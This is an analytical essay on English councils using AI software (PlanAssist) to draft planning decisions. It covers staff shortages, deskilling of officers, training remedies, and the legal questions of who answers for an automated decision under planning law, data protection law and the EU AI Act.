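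The shortage is worst among the people best placed to supervise. London Loves Business, in an article that also promotes a building contractor, gives figures from a 2025 report by the Royal Town Planning Institute. Of the authorities surveyed, 96.9 per cent had difficulty recruiting principal officers and team leaders, and 90.8 per cent had difficulty with senior planners. Graduate posts were the easiest to fill. More than half of council planners were over 45, and about 16 per cent expected to retire within three years. Only 65 of 337 authorities responded, but in MHCLG's 2023 survey senior and mid-level posts were also the hardest to fill in the teams that handle applications.

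Councils may also lack people who understand the software. Inside Housing's *More than half of planning teams lack capacity to meet strategic goals* reports on a survey by Public Practice, a social enterprise, which found that 70 per cent of teams needed to recruit people with digital and data skills and that nine in ten of those posts went unfilled. The survey didn't measure readiness for AI, but a council that can't hire a data specialist will struggle to audit an AI system without help.

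These shortages are a good reason to automate, because software that drafts reports lets a council's existing officers handle more applications. But a council that employs graduates to approve AI drafts still needs somebody who can tell when a draft is wrong. That work falls to the few senior officers, who would also have to train the graduates, audit the software and take the most difficult cases. If the graduates learn less from routine work, fewer of them will be ready to replace those officers when they retire.

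### Using the time that software saves

Supporters of automation reply that the software frees the time needed to solve this problem. Officers who spend less time checking forms can take on harder cases and get more practice at important judgements, and senior officers can spend more time teaching.

Bainbridge's own argument partly supports this reply. She accepts that operators who deal with alarms throughout the day get plenty of experience controlling the process. Similarly, an officer who rewrites nearly three drafts in ten is still using her judgement regularly. The danger grows as the software improves and she has less to correct. This is why Bainbridge thinks the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training.

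The Norwegian results support the reply less strongly. AI improved the less experienced doctors' work while they were using it, which is useful if a council must rely on junior staff. But it didn't clearly make them better at working without it.

Councils would also probably not have much time left over for training. If software saved 2.9 hours on every small application, as in the earlier five-hour example, an average council would gain about 2,090 hours a year, a little more than one full-time officer works. By the housebuilders' figures, the average council is short of about eight staff. Managers with late applications will be tempted to spend all the saved hours on them, so councils probably need to set aside training time before the software arrives.

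### Keeping officers in practice

Bainbridge's simplest suggestion is to let operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. A council could do something similar by withholding the software's draft for one application in ten. In the example above, this would give each officer 12 unaided cases a year and take the council about 210 hours, a tenth of the time saved. The council could also compare the officers' conclusions with the drafts they hadn't seen. The Groningen hospital that makes every fifth throat cancer plan by hand already gets this kind of comparison.

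Bainbridge proposes unaided practice but doesn't test it. The Polish study suggests that a little practice may not be enough. Doctors there did 648 of the 1,382 later examinations (47 per cent) without AI. If AI did cause the fall in detection, that much unaided work didn't prevent it.

Rotation would give officers longer periods without the software, perhaps three months a year. The last phase of the Norwegian trial resembles this, and its results are consistent with skill surviving or returning when people go back to working alone. But the trial had no comparison group that kept using AI, so it can't show that the break made any difference. Rotation would also be awkward for a small council, since the officers without software would clear fewer applications.

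A third remedy is to train people on past failures. For plant operators, Bainbridge recommends simulators, which can be quite primitive if the aim is only to teach how a process normally behaves. The planning equivalent could be a set of old applications, some with faults that the council discovered later, such as a forgotten extension or a misplaced conservation area. Trainees would look for the faults without the trainer telling them which applications had any.

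Training can't cover faults that nobody has encountered yet, so Bainbridge wants operators to learn general strategies for solving problems. She thinks it is a mistake to train people only to follow procedures when their job is to handle what the procedures leave out. An officer, for example, could learn to ask which record each statement in a draft came from, and how the decision would change if that record were wrong.

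She also warns against making the computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Planting faulty drafts in officers' live queues carries some of this risk. The council could reduce that risk by telling officers in advance that some drafts are tests and identifying the tests soon afterwards.

Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each person works for one period with AI and one without it, in random order. The councils testing PlanAssist could run one. At the start and after each period, their officers would assess a fresh set of old applications without the software, and researchers would count how many of the known faults each officer found. Including both new graduates and officers with 20 years' experience would show whether the software mainly weakens skills people already have or stops beginners from acquiring them.

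## Who answers for an automated plan

Sign-off may be meant to stop bad plans. How well it does this depends on how many faults planning officers catch and how often their changes help. It may also be meant to ensure that somebody answers for the plan. A neighbour who loses daylight to a new building can ask the officer why, complain about the answer, and expect an officer who never opened the file to face consequences. She can't do any of this with a program, even one that makes fewer mistakes.

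The second purpose could justify sign-off even if officers caught few faults. But the person who signs must have the power to decide and a real chance to use it.

### Who holds the power to decide

In England, the local planning authority, usually the council, has the power to decide planning applications. Section 101 of the Local Government Act 1972 lets the council delegate the decision to a committee, a sub-committee, an officer or another authority, as Local Government Lawyer's *Definitely Delegate Maybe* explains. The decision is still legally the council's, according to Estates Gazette, so a neighbour who goes to court over a wrongly approved extension challenges the council, not the officer.

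Parliament once tied planning decisions more closely to individuals. Under the *Town and Country Planning Act 1971*, a council could delegate applications only "to the officer by name", and the officer could hand any of them back.

The law currently requires only "an officer". The UK Government's *Town and Country Planning (Discharge of Local Planning Authority Functions) (England) Regulations* (2026), in force since 31 October, divide applications into two lists. Officers must decide everything on the first, which includes householder applications, minor commercial ones, and schemes of up to nine homes on less than half a hectare. The second covers larger schemes and work on listed buildings. Officers decide these too, unless a nominated officer and a nominated councillor agree to send one to committee because it raises a significant local issue or planning matter. Applications in which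 the council, a councillor or an officer has an interest follow separate rules.

Many councils used to let a ward councillor send a disputed extension to committee, or sent it there automatically after a set number of objections. Neither is possible now, as the law firm Lester Aldridge's *National Scheme Of Delegation* (2026) explains, and a court may quash a committee decision that an officer should have made. Councillors can still comment, but the barristers at 39 Essex Chambers, writing about the draft Regulations in June, concluded that a council couldn't require its committee to agree before an officer gives approval.

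For a kitchen extension, a planning officer is normally the only person at the council who can grant or refuse permission. The government has given officers this responsibility at the same time as it is asking some of them to start from PlanAssist's drafts. The government must review the Regulations by 31 October 2028, about ten months after it hopes to have offered PlanAssist to every council.

### Could software decide instead?

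The Regulations don't mention software, but their wording seems to rule out letting it decide householder applications. An officer must "determine" them, and section 101 doesn't list computers among those to whom a council may delegate. According to New Law Journal, a paper by the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, also notes that AI has no legal personality. A council that let PlanAssist issue permissions by itself would therefore probably be acting unlawfully. This is an inference from the wording, not a court ruling.

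The requirement covers some very mechanical work. The first list includes certificates of lawfulness, which confirm that a project doesn't need a planning application. A certificate for a 3-metre kitchen extension may require little more than measuring the extension and checking the house's history, but an officer still has to decide it. The requirement would now also be an obstacle to Milton Keynes's 2018 plan to let AI make decisions on permitted development.

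The Regulations also forbid councils from limiting an officer's discretion over the outcome. A council that told its officers to follow PlanAssist's recommendation on every routine case would probably break this rule. An instruction to clear forty drafts a day would be harder to challenge, although it might have nearly the same effect.

Councils and ministers can still take officers out of routine cases by making rules that reduce what needs a decision, and the politicians who make those rules answer for them. Ministers did this when they created permitted development rights. A council can do it for a particular area by making a local development order, which grants permission in advance for a type of building.

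The Regulations don't specify how much work an officer must do to have "determined" an application. The closest court case is about a human assistant. Hackney Council in London refused consent for an illuminated advertisement, and the applicant appealed to the Planning Inspectorate. A junior "appeal planning officer" visited the site and recommended dismissing the appeal. The inspector didn't visit, and accepted the recommendation in a single sentence, according to Local Government Lawyer's *PINS appeals planning officer scheme found procedurally unfair*.

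The High Court ruled against the Inspectorate in 2022, and the law firm Browne Jacobson discussed what the ruling meant for delegation by public bodies. The Court of Appeal reversed the ruling in 2023. Local Government Lawyer's *Court of Appeal overturns judgment on use of appeal planning officers* reports that Lord Justice Lewis found that the inspector had made the decision and that the process was fair.

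A council could cite this case to defend an officer who adopted a PlanAssist draft with a one-line note. The comparison is imperfect because the inspector's assistant was a person. According to Landmark Chambers' *Court of Appeal judgment given in appeal*, she had also discussed the case and the site visit with him, whereas an officer who approves a draft unread hasn't discussed it with anyone.

Courts have a practical reason to want a human decision-maker. A planning decision can be unlawful if whoever made it ignored something relevant. An officer can write down what she considered, but the Law Commission observes in the same paper that it may be difficult to tell what an AI system took into account (PPC Land, *Law Commission publishes discussion paper on AI legal challenges*). The Commission has since started a project on automated decisions by public bodies. It describes judicial review,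 the usual way to challenge these bodies in court, as "not well-suited" to such decisions (Legal Futures, *Automated decision-making among new Law Commission projects*).

### Meaningful human involvement

Data protection law has its own rules on automated decisions, and they are now more permissive than planning law. The old British rule generally prohibited organisations from making significant decisions about people by computer alone. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced it with one that allows most of these decisions if the organisation tells the person about the decision and lets them comment on it, contest it and ask for a human to intervene. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* explains that the change took full effect on 5 February 2026 and isn't retroactive.

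The safeguards apply when a decision has a legal or similarly significant effect and there was "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act doesn't define that phrase, but it lets ministers do so later. The most detailed interpretation so far is a draft from the data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), titled *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The ICO expects a trained person to review each decision while it can still change, consider the relevant data, and have the authority to alter the result. Under the draft, neither designing the system nor making spot checks is enough, because spot checks leave some decisions unreviewed.

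The table gives the likely position for a householder application, assuming the data protection rules cover it. It combines the wording of the two laws, the draft guidance and the Hackney case, and no court has confirmed it.

| Arrangement | Planning law | Data protection law |
|---|---|---|
| The officer studies each case and can change the draft | Lawful | Meaningful involvement |
| The officer approves drafts unread | Open to challenge | Probably no meaningful involvement, so safeguards apply |
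| Unflagged drafts take effect without an officer | Probably unlawful | Allowed with safeguards |
| Auditors check a sample afterwards | Probably unlawful without an officer's decision | Allowed with safeguards |

Planning law is therefore the main legal obstacle to supervision by exception in England. Data protection law matters more in the second row, where a council may think that its officers are deciding when they aren't. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* gives the example of a hiring manager who clicks to reject a candidate because of a low automated score, which doesn't count as meaningful involvement. The ICO also found that many employers called their recruitment software "decision support" when people had little real part in the decisions (Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*).

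It is less clear whether the rules cover planning decisions at all. The regulator treats granting or refusing a permit as a legal effect. But under its draft, the rules apply only if the system evaluates personal information, and they exclude a computer that only applies a rule people have already set, such as which payment cards a shop accepts. Comparing a kitchen's depth with a 4-metre limit looks like applying a rule of that kind. Weighing a neighbour's letter about her living room might be a decision under the Act, though most of a planning report is about a building rather than a person.

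Health information would make automation harder, because the Act restricts automated decisions based even partly on it. If software decided the earlier application for a ground-floor bedroom and relied on the fact that the father can no longer climb stairs, the council would need either explicit consent or a legal basis that also served a substantial public interest.

The same Act sets a looser test for the intelligence services, under which a decision is entirely automated only if nobody had an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. Because this test doesn't require human involvement to be "meaningful", a plan would not count as entirely automated if an officer could have stopped it but never looked at it.

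In its *written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill Public Bill Committee*, Public Law Project objected that, except in cases involving sensitive data, the new rules took away people's right to have a human meaningfully involved when computers make significant decisions about them. A right to ask for a human later is weaker, because the person must know about it and use it. However, the regulator's definition of human involvement is stricter than the promise that an officer will approve every draft. In *Automated decision making* (2026), Burges Salmon expects the regulator to follow its own draft with a statutory code of practice.

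### The EU's rule on human oversight

The best-known legal duty of human oversight is in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act (2024). It doesn't bind English councils, but it could matter in Ireland, where Garry Miley wants councils to use planning software. Under Article 14, developers must design any system that the Act classes as high-risk so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

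Someone who monitors a running system and can intervene could meet much of this requirement without approving each result. The Act requires approval of individual results for only one high-risk use, identifying people remotely, for example from a face in a crowd. At least two people must confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

Planning permission probably isn't one of those uses. The Act's list doesn't name it, and the nearest entry covers systems that decide who is eligible for essential public assistance benefits and services. Permission to build a larger kitchen doesn't naturally fit that description. The European Commission can add uses to the list.

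The duties haven't started yet either. Those for listed uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new date for high-risk systems as 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws.

### The Planning Inspectorate's declarations

The Planning Inspectorate places responsibility on whoever submits AI-generated material. Under its guidance of September 2026, a party must state what it used AI for, identify the paragraphs or images affected, take responsibility for their accuracy, and describe the checks it made. The party no longer has to name the tool. Haycock reports that if several experts contributed to a document, each one who used AI should make a separate declaration, because a general one is unlikely to be enough.

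The Planning Inspectorate published *Use of artificial intelligence in casework evidence* in 2024. Pinnock and Polycarpou, of the law firm Dentons, complained that its definition of AI was broad enough to cover a spellchecker. When an inspector asked the parties in one infrastructure case, H2 Teesside, whether they had used AI, all who replied said no. The guidance, as revised in February 2026, exempted routine tools and made each party responsible for checking what its AI produced.

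The guidance isn't legally binding, but an inspector may treat improper use of AI as unreasonable behaviour, which can lead to an order to pay the other side's costs. In cases about major infrastructure, examiners can reject a submission that uses AI without declaring it. *Infrastructure Planning Blog 70* (Mondaq, 2026) favours a clearer warning about costs for people whose AI invents objections.

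Councils could borrow the idea for their own decisions. A signature at the end of a PlanAssist report doesn't show what the officer did. If she also recorded that she had compared the measurements with the latest drawing and looked up the conservation area on the council's own map, the council would know which statements she had checked and could see whether officers ever had time to check the rest.

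### Ben Green's argument against oversight rules

Making officers responsible for an automated plan doesn't help much if they can't check it adequately. Ben Green makes this argument about governments in general in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He studied 41 policies that required people to oversee government algorithms. Some restricted fully automated decisions, others emphasised that officials could depart from the algorithm's advice, and others required human involvement to be meaningful. Green then reviewed the evidence on how people use algorithms and concluded that they generally can't do what these policies expect of them.

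He also argues that such policies can do harm. If critics doubt whether a system is accurate or fair, the agency can reply that a person makes the final decision. This reassures people, so the agency can keep using the system without showing that it works. If the system causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the official who was supposed to stop it.

Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the case and decide whether to approve it.

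PlanAssist is open to this criticism because ministers promise that an officer will approve its output, but give no figures to show that this check works. The 12-month trial could supply those figures before the national rollout if the councils measure how often the software makes errors and what share of them officers catch.

One reply to Green is that people's ability to check depends on what they are checking. Radiotherapy physicists were better at catching wrong doses than wrong margins, so a rule requiring human review may work for some faults and fail for others. Green could accept this, since he asks for evidence about each form of oversight, but it counts against treating all oversight as a formality.

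Another reply is that removing the officer would take away someone who can refuse a plan, and whom the neighbour could try to persuade, without improving the software. Green doesn't propose replacing weak oversight with none, so this objection applies more to people who cite him in favour of full automation.

His proposal could also be slow. If each of England's 317 councils reviewed each system separately, small councils might give up on useful software. But PlanAssist is a single national product, so one published review could serve most councils, with local checks of each council's maps and policies.

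### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that when a complex automated system fails, the nearest human operator may take the blame, even if that person had little control over what happened. This protects the reputation of the technology and of the organisations behind it. The title compares the operator to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside.

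One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A control room light went out when the system signaled the valve to close, whether or not it had closed. As a result, the operators misunderstood what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling. They made a serious mistake, but the designers had given them a misleading instrument.

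Another case is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots put the aircraft into a stall. Much of the blame fell on them, but Elish points out that automation had left pilots with less practice at flying by hand, as Bainbridge had warned it would.

Suppose PlanAssist's draft omits a protected tree because the council's map is two years out of date. The planning officer, who has ten minutes for each draft, approves it, and the builders cut through the tree's roots. The staff who maintain the map and the manager who set her workload could each have prevented this more easily than she could, but her name is on the approval.

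Part of this objection has good answers. Unlike those pilots, an officer rarely has to act in an emergency. The council is also legally responsible for the decision, so she won't normally have to compensate the owners or the neighbours. She could still lose her reputation or her job.

Professionals regularly answer for work they didn't do. A senior officer signs a junior colleague's report, and we don't usually call this unfair. But she knows the colleague, can ask how he reached a conclusion, and can send the report back. PlanAssist gives officers some of this by linking to its sources. The council would have to supply the rest, including enough time and an assurance that nobody will penalise them for the delay when they refuse a bad draft. It should also keep a copy of what the software showed the officer, so an investigator can tell whether she ignored a warning or never received one.

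### Other ways to place responsibility

Making the council as a whole responsible has a clear advantage, because the council chooses the software, maintains the local data, sets the workload and can pay compensation. The law already works mostly this way, but neighbours have few ways to use it. They can't appeal against a permission. They can go to court, normally within six weeks, but a judge will consider whether the decision was lawful, not whether it was a good one. They can also complain to the local government ombudsman, who may recommend compensation but can't cancel the permission.

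Vendors are better placed than officers to fix a fault that affects every council, but at present they seem to risk little. According to the RICS Land Journal, a magazine for surveyors, software providers carry no legal liability for inaccurate AI output, which leaves the professional who uses it fully exposed. A contract could change this, and the ministry can bargain harder than a single council because it buys for the whole country. A fair contract might make the vendor pay when the software misreads a correct map, and the council pay when the map is wrong. Vendors might respond by insisting that an officer approve everything, so that they could blame the officer.

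A right of appeal to a person would let software decide first and bring in an officer only when somebody objected. This is close to what data protection law now requires for automated decisions. In planning, it would miss most harmful mistakes unless neighbours could appeal too. If software wrongly approved eight applications and wrongly refused two, applicants would have a reason to appeal only against the two refusals. Neighbours would need time to appeal before building started, which would cancel some of the time saved by automation.

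Published audits would show whether the arrangement works. The guidance on the new delegation rules already advises councils to record, regularly report and publish their reasons for sending an application to committee or keeping it with officers. They could do the same for software, reporting how many planted faults officers caught, what caused the errors found later, and how much time officers had for each draft. Councillors can no longer decide householder applications, but they could use this information to question the managers who set the workload and the ministry that chose the software.
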